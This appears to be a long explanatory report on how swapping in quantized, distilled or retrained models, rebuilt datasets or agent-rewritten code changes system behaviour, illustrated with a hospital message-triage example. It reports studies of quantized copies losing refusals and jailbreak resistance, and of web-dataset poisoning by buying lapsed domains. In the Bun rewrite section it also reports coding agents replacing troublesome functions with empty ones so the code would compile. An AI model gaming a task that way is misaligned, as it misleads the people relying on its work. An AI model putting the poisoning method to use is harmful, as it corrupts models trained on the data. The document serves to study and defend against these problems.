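Engineers often skip or postpone safety tests on a quantized copy if its quality has held up. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that shortcut on 51 combinations of model and precision. Six were small open models from four families at 16-bit precision. The other 45 were quantized copies. Of these, 34 were in GGUF, a format popular for running models locally, at 2 to 8 bits, and 11 were made with AWQ or GPTQ.

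Kadadekar measured quality by comparing each copy's text with reference answers on tasks such as summarising, and by scoring its coherence. The safety tests measured whether the copy refused harmful requests, resisted jailbreaks, answered truthfully and avoided biased answers. A copy counted as a "hidden-danger" case if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its quality score stayed within 2 points of the original's or rose. Nine copies met that definition, with refusal rates falling by 12 to 68 points. A tenth narrowly missed it because its quality score fell by slightly more than 2 points.

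| Model | Quantization | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
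| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The quantization method mattered more than the nominal number of bits. None of the 22 GGUF copies at 4 bits or more was a hidden-danger case, although one 4-bit copy failed the study's later checks. The 12 GGUF copies at 3 and 2 bits included two cases and the near miss. AWQ and GPTQ also use 4 bits, yet three of five AWQ copies and four of six GPTQ copies were hidden-danger cases. Two others, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality and safety together, which a quality check would have caught.

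Part of the gap between methods may come from the serving software, because the GGUF copies ran on Ollama and the others did not.

Kadadekar also found no rule linking quality to safety that held across models. In all 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. The quality tests could miss lost refusals because how well a model summarizes an article doesn't show how it handles a request for help with a crime. It is unclear why some copies lost their refusals. Quantization introduced 1.39 times more error into the neurons (single units in the network) that responded most strongly to harmful prompts, but it did so in harmless copies as well as dangerous ones.

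The study only tested models of up to about 7 billion parameters, using English prompts and single exchanges. The main judge of the answers was Google's Gemma 3 12B. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of them, agreed with Gemma on 89.9 percent, and overturned none of the ten cases. The two judges could make the same mistakes, though, and no human checked their labels. Refusal rates based on Gemma's labels never changed by more than 8.18 points for any 3-bit copy, so the 3-bit case in the table would not qualify on that measure.

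Other studies found much smaller effects. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of up to 9 billion parameters at 8 and 4 bits, using a different quantization method, and no model's refusal rate on dangerous prompts moved by more than 3.5 points. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.3 percent to 80.6 percent with AWQ and 78.7 percent with GPTQ, while Gemma 7B's share hardly changed.

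The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In Kadadekar's results, AWQ and GPTQ caused losses of over 60 points for Llama 3.2 1B, a little over 20 for the 3B version and 12 to 16 for Mistral 7B. This suggests that very small models are the most fragile, although six models are too few to establish it. A drop of 68 points is probably exceptional, but an integrator cannot tell from a quality score whether its copy is one of the exceptions.

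*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) supports that conclusion with a broader comparison, which measured how much of the original's ability and reliability survived in 17 compressed models. Models that kept more of their ability also tended to stay more truthful, but ability and safety were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.04). With 17 models, the comparison could detect only a strong relationship, so a weak one could still exist.

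A copy can also match the original on one ability test and do worse on another. A GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.4 percent on a general knowledge test, the same as the original. On a similar test averaged over 14 languages, the copy scored 49.3 percent and the original 56.0 percent. If the hospital checked such a copy only on English messages, it might not notice that the sorter had become worse for patients who write in other languages.

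Some systems compress the prompt instead of the weights. A separate network, the encoder, converts a long text into a compact numerical form, which the language model reads instead. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, passed harmful requests through such encoders. Llama 3.1 8B refused 96.2 percent of them as ordinary text and 36.5 percent in compressed form. For Mistral 7B, with another type of encoder, the rate fell from 62.8 to 10.9 percent. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at or near zero, so a test with only harmless requests would not have revealed the drop.

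Nguyen and Lin attribute the loss to the encoders' training, which rewards preserving a text's meaning but not whatever in a harmful request triggers a refusal. Consistent with this explanation, the internal signal that normally accompanies a refusal collapsed after compression, and adding a correction to the compressed form brought refusals back almost to their original level. This was a stress test, though, and the effect is probably smaller in normal use, where most systems compress a long background document and leave the user's question as ordinary text.

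### Distilled and fine-tuned copies

Distillation trains a student model to imitate the answers or word probabilities of a teacher model. A supplier might replace a large model with a distilled one that is faster and cheaper to run, and might keep the product name. Quantization only rounds the existing weights, but distillation produces a different, usually smaller set. The student learns to copy the teacher on the training examples, and its behaviour on other inputs depends on how well that imitation generalises.

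The losses can be very uneven. Von Rad and colleagues tested a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its parameters. It kept 95 percent of the original's score on knowledge tests, 61 percent on reasoning and 45 percent on following instructions. A sorter needs to follow instructions, because the hospital's definition of "urgent" is in the prompt. A supplier that advertised only the knowledge figure would mislead the hospital, even though the figure is accurate.

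Safety behaviour also changes unevenly. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning model with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic output only slightly more often (20.3 percent against 17.7), but gave stereotyped answers more than twice as often (10.5 percent against 4.9). They protected private information better. A single safety score would mix these changes together.

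Further training can weaken a model's safety even when it is meant to improve it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make small models resist jailbreaks by fine-tuning them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1 percent of the time. Against Gemma 2 2B, one of the small models, the success rate rose from 5.0 percent before the training to an average of 19.7 percent afterwards. Training runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same result, so random variation does not explain the increase. The success rate rose by 8.4 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and by less than one point for Qwen3 14B. An integrator that fine-tunes a supplier's model on its own messages is also replacing the model, and should not assume that the supplier's safety results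 still apply.

### A model retrained to the same recipe

If a supplier loses a model's weights but still has the training data and code, retraining will almost certainly produce different weights. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues gave what has become the standard account of the consequences, which they called underspecification. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on data unlike their training data. The training and test data do not specify which of the many adequate solutions training should find.

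The hospital could run into this even if the training recipe stayed the same. If most urgent messages in last year's mail arrived at night, one training run might produce a model that relies partly on the time of arrival, and another a model that relies on the wording. Both would do equally well on a test taken from the same mail, so the test wouldn't reveal the difference. If the hospital then opened a daytime online clinic, the first model would start missing urgent messages.

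*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured this effect in speech recognition by adapting the same model six times to the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. On new recordings from a familiar source, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection unlike the training data, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and a version's result on the familiar recordings did not predict its result on the unfamiliar ones. With a larger model and three seeds, the spread was 0.06 points on the familiar recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice. The study adapted an existing model, so it may understate the differences between versions that a supplier trains from scratch.

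Seed-to-seed variation also weakens claims that a retrained model is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* examines what a significant difference between two models means if two seeds of one model can also differ significantly. In its simulations, accounting for this variation raised the evidence needed to say that one model outperforms another. A supplier that trains several versions and ships the one with the best score may be selecting partly for luck.

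### Another supplier's model

Switching to another supplier's model changes the training data, design, fine-tuning and refusal policy all at once. The two models may have learned from much of the same public text, so they probably share some errors. But the extent of the shared errors can vary, so the hospital has to measure it on its own messages.

Many integrators lose the chance to do that. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five genuine migrations away from retired models happened after the old model was shut off. The share was larger when the provider had given less notice, and the failures were often quiet. Once the old model is shut off, nobody can run it on new test cases, and integrators that never saved its answers cannot count the new errors.

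The prompt further complicates the comparison, as it did in the Pentagon's tests. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a company's method for moving products to new models roughly once a year, also treats the model and prompt as coupled. The error rate e_new therefore applies to a particular model and prompt together, and it can change whenever someone rewrites the prompt.

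*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio adapts its prompts to a new model. Engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model and rewrite the prompts for those that fail until every task passes. Then they run regression tests, which check that the existing workload still functions. If any fail, they add tests to the first set and start again. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

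The procedure is sensible, but once engineers have rewritten prompts until every test passes, a perfect result no longer estimates how the system will do on new messages. The hospital could avoid this by setting aside some of its urgent messages and letting nobody look at them until the prompt is final. The 20 misses in swap A are a useful estimate only if they come from messages set aside in this way.

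Suppose the hospital did this and also saved the old model's answers. Comparing the two sets of answers message by message, staff find that both models missed 6 messages and that the new model missed another 14 that the old one had caught. The hospital could not have learned this from the models' identical scores of 98 percent. Staff can then read the 14 messages. If nine are from parents writing about infants, the hospital can send every message about an infant straight to a nurse until someone fixes the prompt. If the 14 have nothing obvious in common, the remedy is less clear, and some of the misses may come from the rewritten text-preparation module instead of the model.

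## Why a rebuilt dataset is not the original dataset

The hospital could compare its two models message by message only because both had processed the same messages. In swap B it has to rebuild the test set, so the new model processes different messages. Suppliers have the same problem when they must rebuild a model's training data before retraining it.

People mainly rebuild datasets by collecting new items under the old instructions, relabeling the old items, downloading them again from a saved list of links, or filtering them after a legal or safety complaint. Rebuilding a training set changes what a model learns, while rebuilding a test set changes the score of an unchanged model, and readers may wrongly attribute that change to the model.

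### Collected again by the same instructions

The classic experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its validation set, the standard test of image recognition since 2012, has 50,000 images, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "barbershop" or "pier". In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to build a second test set so similar to the original that models would score the same on both.

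The researchers took photographs from the original source, the image site Flickr, and used only those uploaded in a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw 48 candidate images for a label and picked the ones that fitted. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers mixed in images from the old validation set to measure how often workers confirmed its labels. They then chose ten new images per label so that the confirmation rates matched those of the old set.

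Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, and the best one fell from 83 to 72 percent. Chance could explain about one point of the drop. On a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set than older ones, and the ranking of the models barely changed. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the drop. Researchers had tuned their models on the same ImageNet images for years, and the newest models had been through the most tuning, so overfitting should have made them lose the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues then looked at how the images were chosen. They drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled images from all three rebuilt sets.

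| How they chose the images | Average share of workers confirming the label | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old set's confirmation rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Confirmed by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Confirmed most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The same models' average accuracy thus varied by 14 points depending on a detail of selection that few dataset instructions would mention.

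Why did the matched set turn out harder, when its confirmation rate was slightly above the old set's 71 percent? Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear an image is. The Flickr pool held more doubtful images than the old set, whose makers had already filtered it. Some doubtful images got lucky with their ten workers, and the researchers matched them to old images that really were clear. In a simplified model of this process, the mixture that results is:

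rebuilt set = n/(n + c) × original + c/(n + c) × unfiltered pool

Here n is the number of workers per image, and c is a constant that is larger when the candidates differ less in clarity. With c = 4, 29 percent of the rebuilt set resembles the unfiltered pool when there are ten workers per image, and 9 percent does when there are 40.

Engstrom's team had 40 workers judge each image and found a confirmation rate of 85.2 percent for the original dataset and 80.7 percent for the rebuilt one. After correcting for this difference, the team could not explain 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

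*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. Many photographs show several things, and a model is marked wrong if it names one that isn't the official label. When any valid label was accepted, the accuracy drops across 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11. The paper reports several valid labels for 48 percent of the new images and 16 percent of the old. But those two figures come from different relabelling projects, and *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found several valid labels on 33 percent of the old images, so the difference is probably smaller. The noise explanation has firmer support, because the gap also widened, from 12 to 14 points, when Engstrom's team repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per image.

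Under either explanation, rebuilding the dataset caused much of the drop. ImageNet's makers had documented their process unusually well, and the experts who repeated it were trying to match the original. A hospital team with only a supplier's instructions has little reason to expect a closer match.

### Relabelled

Volkov and colleagues kept ImageNet's validation images and replaced the labels. Seven trained annotators, with suggestions from AI models, found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8 percent of the images showed nothing from the 1,000 classes.

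The new labels raised some models' scores more than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 percent, partly because the new labels accept any of several answers. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, rose only from 91.3 to 91.4 percent. Its lead shrank by five points although neither model had changed, likely because EVA-02 had learned the old labellers' habits along with the objects. If the hospital's nurses relabel old test messages, the old and new models' scores could likewise shift by different amounts.

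A model trained on the new labels would also learn new definitions. The annotators had to keep revising their guidelines as they worked, for instance to settle whether a toy gun counts as a gun. A team rebuilding a dataset from the instructions written in advance would have to settle such cases again, perhaps differently.

Even deleting items from a dataset can change a model's score. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) found 29 pairs of identical validation images with a different label on each copy, so no model could get both right. After the researchers removed these pairs and the images that also appeared in the training set, accuracy rose by 0.7 points for one model and 1 point for another.

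### Downloaded again from a list of links

Many web datasets are published as lists of web addresses, often with a caption or label for each, to avoid the storage costs and copyright trouble of distributing the images or documents themselves. Anyone who later uses the list gets whatever those addresses serve on the day of download.

In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) tested how much of their own index of 122 million texts from German academic websites could still be downloaded on 3 August 2026. An estimated 36 percent of the web pages and 40 percent of the PDF documents were still available, but only 5 percent of the pages and 8 percent of the PDFs yielded exactly the stored text. Of the pages from February 2013, 19 percent were still available, compared with 75 percent of those from June 2025. A model trained on a copy rebuilt today would therefore learn mostly from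 recent pages.

Unchanged files did not always produce the same text either. Of the PDFs that downloaded, 56 percent matched the archived file bit for bit, but the text-recognition software reproduced the stored text from only 36 percent of those matching files.

The rebuilder's own filtering rules remove more images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a download from DataComp, a large collection of image links. About 76 percent of 372 million links still returned a file, but only 40 percent gave a usable image, mainly because the project rejected small images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that images that failed to download differed a little from those that survived, being slightly larger on average and showing more faces.

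A rebuilt dataset can reach its intended size even when some of the original images are no longer available. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a collection of links to labelled images, with a program that replaced every dead link with another from a reserve of 1.7 million until it had exactly 100,000 images. Two people who ran the program a year apart would get different sets of 100,000 images.

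An address can also keep working but return different content. If a domain name's owner doesn't renew it, anyone can buy it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million image links. The captions in the list stay fixed, so an attacker who buys a domain can change only the images.

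That is enough to corrupt a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model then gave a chosen image the label they wanted in 60 percent of attempts. They also bought some lapsed domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

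Innocent changes are far more common. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals bit for bit. Websites routinely resize, crop or re-encode their images.

### Filtered after a complaint

LAION-5B was a list of 5.8 billion captioned image links from the German non-profit LAION. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew the dataset. It released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared its records with lists of known images from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links.

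LAION also filtered more broadly. One version of Re-LAION-5B omits images that a classifier scored above 0.95 for unsafe content and whose text contained suspicious keywords, about 65 million in all. The other lowers the threshold to 0.45 and omits about 176 million. For every link that matched the lists, the filters removed roughly 29,000 others in the first version and 79,000 in the second. That may be a sensible tradeoff, but it makes the replacement a different dataset. If a developer drew a test for an unsafe-image detector from the stricter version, the test would lack most of the cases the detector is supposed to catch.

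LAION gave the new dataset a new name, which GM did not do for its ignition switch. It also published lists that let owners of old copies delete the same items. However, the removals it reported total at most 176 million pairs, too few to explain the fall from 5.8 to 5.5 billion, even allowing for rounding.

Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on LAION data, remained easy to get until Runway ML removed it around the time the cleaned dataset was released.

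### Pinning a dataset down

The surest way to preserve a dataset is to keep copies of its items. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) can do this because its images are out of copyright. Where that is impossible, a dataset's maker can publish a hash of each item, and the downloader can discard anything that doesn't match. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now come with such hashes.

Checking each image against an exact hash stops the lapsed-domain attack, but it would also reject 1.8 million of the 2.9 million surviving Conceptual Captions images. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep many of them, but attackers can design images to fool it. The hash must also be computed from the image itself. LAION at first published hashes of each link and caption, which would stay the same if the image changed.

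With many items, it is convenient to combine all the hashes into one. A Merkle tree does this in pairs. Suppose the hospital has four test messages, m1 to m4, each stored together with its correct urgency level. H is the hash function, and the sign ‖ means "followed by":

h1 = H(m1), h2 = H(m2), h3 = H(m3), h4 = H(m4)

h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)

root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The hospital writes the root in its test report. If someone later changes m3 from "urgent" to "routine", then h3, h34 and the root all change. Because h12 still matches and h34 does not, staff need to check only m3 and m4 to find the alteration.

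The tree also lets an auditor confirm that m3 was in the test without reading the other patients' messages. The hospital hands over m3, h4 and h12, and the auditor recomputes the root. A single hash of the list of hashes would also reveal a change, but checking one item would require the whole list. With the tree, checking one item among a million takes 20 hashes.

A version record lists each version's root, its date, and what changed and why. Croissant, a machine-readable format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, has fields for a version number and a hash of each file, and it describes the data's structure so that programs can load it. If a file is a list of links, the hash protects only the list. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, answers standard questions for human readers about why people made the dataset, how they collected and labelled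 it, and which uses suit it. The maker can sign the root, and an AIBOM can point to the dataset. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to do this, a training-data field in the AIBOM.

A matching hash shows only that the data hasn't changed. ImageNet's 2012 labels would still match their hashes today, even though about 12 percent of them are wrong. Data can also be corrupted before it is hashed. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited Wikipedia articles just before a scheduled snapshot could get false text into 6.5 percent of the articles, and the snapshot would still match its hash. A hash also doesn't show whether the sample represents the intended use. The hospital's test messages could match their root even if none were about a child.

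### Swap B: a test that became easier

Suppose the supplier's lost test set had 800 plain urgent messages and 200 hard ones, such as a complaint about parking that mentions chest tightness in the middle. The old model missed 1 percent of the plain messages and 6 percent of the hard ones, which makes 8 + 12 = 20 misses out of 1,000 and a score of 98 percent.

To be sure of the correct answers in the rebuilt set, the hospital's staff keep only messages on which all their nurses agree. The easiest ImageNet sample similarly favoured images that most workers confirmed. The new set has 900 plain messages and 100 hard ones. The new model misses 1 percent of the plain messages (9) and 11 percent of the hard ones (11), for a total of 20 misses, so it also scores 98 percent.

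On the lost set, the new model would have missed 8 + 22 = 30 messages. It misses nearly twice as many hard messages as the old model, but the two reports show the same score.

The hospital can avoid this if it acts within the 90 days' notice. Staff can run the old model on the rebuilt set, where it would miss 9 + 6 = 15 messages against the new model's 20. That gap is half what it would have been on the original set, but it still shows that the old model misses fewer messages. The ImageNet experiment gives some reason to trust such a comparison, since the models kept almost the same order when their scores fell. If the old model is no longer available, staff can still ask the supplier what share of its test messages was hard and reweight the new results to match. With 20 percent hard messages, the new model's estimated score falls to 97 percent. This works only if the supplier recorded the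 share and defined "hard" the same way the hospital does.

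## Why a rewritten software module may not match the original

The hospital's text-preparation module shortens any message longer than 800 words before the model receives it. The old version kept the last 800 words because patients often leave their worst symptom until the end. In swap C, the coding agent's version keeps the first 800. It passes all the hospital's tests for the module because no test message is longer than 800 words.

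A patient who mentions chest pain in the last line of a long message may now get a routine rating, even if the model itself works perfectly. The hospital's original trial used the old module, so its results cannot rule this out.

### What the surrounding code does

Language models take in numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a number for each. Text that looks the same on a screen can produce different tokens. For example, a computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two usually give different tokens. If the original module converted every message to one form and the rewritten one doesn't, some Spanish messages will reach the model in a form that was rare in its training data.

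If patients can attach photographs, the software must shrink them to the size the model accepts. Two image libraries can produce different pictures even if both call their method "bilinear" resizing. One averages all the original pixels that each new pixel replaces. The other uses only the nearest four, so it can lose a faint rash or turn it into speckle. Some libraries also store colours in the order blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue. If a rewrite switches to a library with a different order and doesn't account for this, it swaps red and blue, and a red rash becomes blue.

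Rewriting the code that handles the model's answer can also change how the system behaves. If the model rates urgency from 1 to 5 and the old code alerted a nurse at 4 or above, a rewrite that alerts only above 4 sends no alert for a 4. If the old code read a temperature of "38,5" as 38.5 and the new code drops the comma, it records 385 degrees.

Ollama's extra start-of-text marker and the converter that changed 98 percent of an image classifier's decisions are measured cases of this kind. Anthropic had another on its own servers in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the company's routing software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests to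 Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted, while the fault affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests through Google's cloud. These figures don't measure how much worse the answers were.

Another of the three faults came from a bug in the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes produced the wrong list of likely tokens, but an old workaround had been hiding it. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround when they rewrote the code that picks the next token, because they thought it was no longer necessary. A coding agent could easily make the same mistake by removing lines that look odd.

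### Rewrites in days

Software teams used to avoid rewriting working programs because a rewrite could take years and gave users nothing new. Coding agents have made rewrites much cheaper. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days to rewrite about 535,000 lines. One agent wrote each piece of new code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 and estimated that three engineers would have needed a year.

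Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The post therefore calls for some caution, although it also describes the port's defects in detail.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises an account by Stephen Toub, who led the work. The rewrite took about three and a half months, $120,000 in model costs and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. The team replaced one part at a time and shipped 135 releases, so if a release broke something, engineers had only the latest changes to search. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) mentions automated tests, human review and 128 pull requests, the batches of changes that reviewers approve. The batches averaged over 6,000 lines, so reviewers could hardly have read them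 closely, and *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines.

Sumner tried to change behaviour as little as possible but thought so large a change could not ship without breaking something. Engineer's Codex writes that the existing program can serve as the agents' specification, but that its "hidden behavior is exactly what agents miss".

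Verifying a rewritten module can take longer than writing it. Claude produced a first Rust version of the core of Anthropic's Messages API, the interface through which customers' programs reach Claude, in about a week, but verification took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that checking was harder because users of a live system rely on quirks that no test covers, and because it is difficult to write down everything that "correct" means.

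### Running the old tests on the new code

The usual check is to run the old program's tests on the new one. Each test pairs an input with its expected output, and engineers correct the new code until every test passes. This requires tests that don't depend on the old program's language. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the team rewriting it could use them unchanged.

On Linux alone, the tests made 1.39 million checks. Sumner reports that all of them passed before the merge, that the team skipped or deleted none, and that he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. Confirming this was sensible because agents told to get the code to compile had earlier replaced troublesome functions with empty ones.

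Bun's port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, which its team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the code also added a file to a list that Bun uses to refresh web pages during development. Zig ran that check in every build, but Rust removes checks of this type from release builds, along with any work inside them. As a result, pages refreshed correctly in debug builds but failed to refresh in release builds for some projects.

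Another regression closely resembles swap C. Bun stores long filenames in a list that grows in blocks. The original block size was 2,048, but the agents left a placeholder of 64, which cut the maximum from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272. Some real projects had more, and Bun crashed on them.

A rewritten module can fail a test without being worse than the original. One of Bun's tests expected the program to reject a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version failed because it used less memory per level and read the file successfully. It also fixes 128 bugs in the original, so an exact match was not quite the goal.

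Tests can also miss faults that have no visible effect yet. The day after the merge, someone reported that the new code "fails even the most basic miri checks", according to *99.8% Test Coverage, 0.2% Undefined Behavior* (2026). Miri runs Rust code and flags operations whose results the language does not define. Code containing such operations can pass every test and then break when a new compiler version treats it differently. By July Bun's team was running Miri on a growing part of the code.

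Anthropic began shipping the rewritten Bun inside Claude Code in mid-June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed any change except a faster start. In July the programmer Simon Willison searched the Claude Code program file and found the names of 563 Rust source files, along with a Bun version number that was not yet among Bun's releases on GitHub. Willison (2026) took this as confirmation that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. The lack of complaints is good evidence that ordinary use still worked, but weak evidence about rare cases.

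A rewritten module can pass every available test and still behave differently from the original. Researchers used a mostly automatic method to translate six interpreters (programs that run other programs) from C to Rust. Each had between 6,000 and 23,000 lines. All six translations passed every test available to the method, but they passed 62 to 92 percent of new tests that it had never used. Interpreters are a demanding case because they have to handle any program a user might write.

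Benchmarks leave even more room for differences. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) had a language model translate the coding agent Codex CLI from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmark scores to guide improvements. This is a reasonable way to build a good agent, but as with replacement models, two programs with equal scores can still differ on individual tasks.

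### Giving both versions the same input

In differential testing, engineers give the old and new code the same input and compare the outputs. They set aside differences that don't matter, such as log timestamps. Then someone examines each remaining difference and decides which version is right. Nobody has to write down the correct answers in advance, because the new code's output is compared with the old code's.

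Ladybird, a web browser project, used this method when it moved part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. One developer directed two coding agents through hundreds of small prompts and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust within two weeks. In a post that Willison quotes, the developer says they required byte-for-byte identical output from the start and reports no regressions. The chosen parts suited the method because they were fairly self-contained and already had extensive tests.

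The choice of test inputs matters as much as the comparison, and live traffic is usually a better source than cases a test author invents. In 2016 GitHub described Scientist, a library that runs old and new code on the same live request, gives the user the old result and records any mismatch. Anthropic also checked its new API against the existing one, using teams of Claude agents to track down and fix the differences. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a tool for a US defence research programme that combines translation with equivalence testing.

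Suppose the hospital has saved 10,000 real messages, of which 3 percent are longer than 800 words. The two modules give the same output for the 9,700 short messages and different output for the 300 long ones. Comparing the two outputs for two or three of the long messages is enough to see why. Even 100 messages picked at random would probably reveal the fault, because the chance that none of them is long is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. The hospital's existing tests could number in the thousands and still miss the fault if none of them used a long message.

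However, some differences are intentional, because the hospital ordered the rewrite to suit the new model. If the new module also puts a heading on every message, all 10,000 outputs differ, and the 300 harmful differences are harder to spot. To avoid this, the agent can first write a version meant to behave exactly like the old module. The agent adds the intended changes only after staff have compared the two. Sumner ported Bun in a similar order, translating it as literally as possible and leaving most of the restructuring for later.

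Differential testing does not detect differences on inputs outside the sample, or faults that both versions share. It also needs a working copy of the old code, which the hospital can keep even after the supplier withdraws the old model, because the module is its own. Modules that take actions need special care during testing. If both versions can page a nurse, running them side by side on live messages pages the nurse twice.

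Engineers can test a wider sample of inputs by fuzzing, which means automatically generating huge numbers of unusual inputs. Bun's team has run its new parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on generated input 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Without an old version to compare against, fuzzing mainly finds crashes, so it can miss errors that don't cause one, such as a module keeping the wrong 800 words.

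### Proving that the two programs agree

A formal proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody thought to try. Engineers first describe both programs in precise mathematical terms. Then they state the claim to prove, which for the hospital's modules is:

for every message m, old(m) = new(m)

Finally, proof software checks a step-by-step argument for the claim, or searches for an input that breaks it. Suppose the message m has k words, w1 to wk. If k is 800 or less, both modules return the whole message and the claim holds, which is why the short tests all passed. If k is 801, the old module returns w2 to w801 and the new one returns w1 to w800. Those are equal only if all 801 words are the same, so almost any message of that length disproves the claim.

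A proof about a module covers only what the module's mathematical description includes, which may leave out the tokenizer or the running time. The C compiler CompCert, for example, comes with a computer-checked proof that compiled programs do what their source code specifies. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah compiled random C programs with several compilers and compared the results. They found errors in every compiler, but CompCert's were in parts that the proof did not cover.

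A new module proven equivalent to the old one also has the old one's faults. If the old module mangled accented letters, the new one does too.

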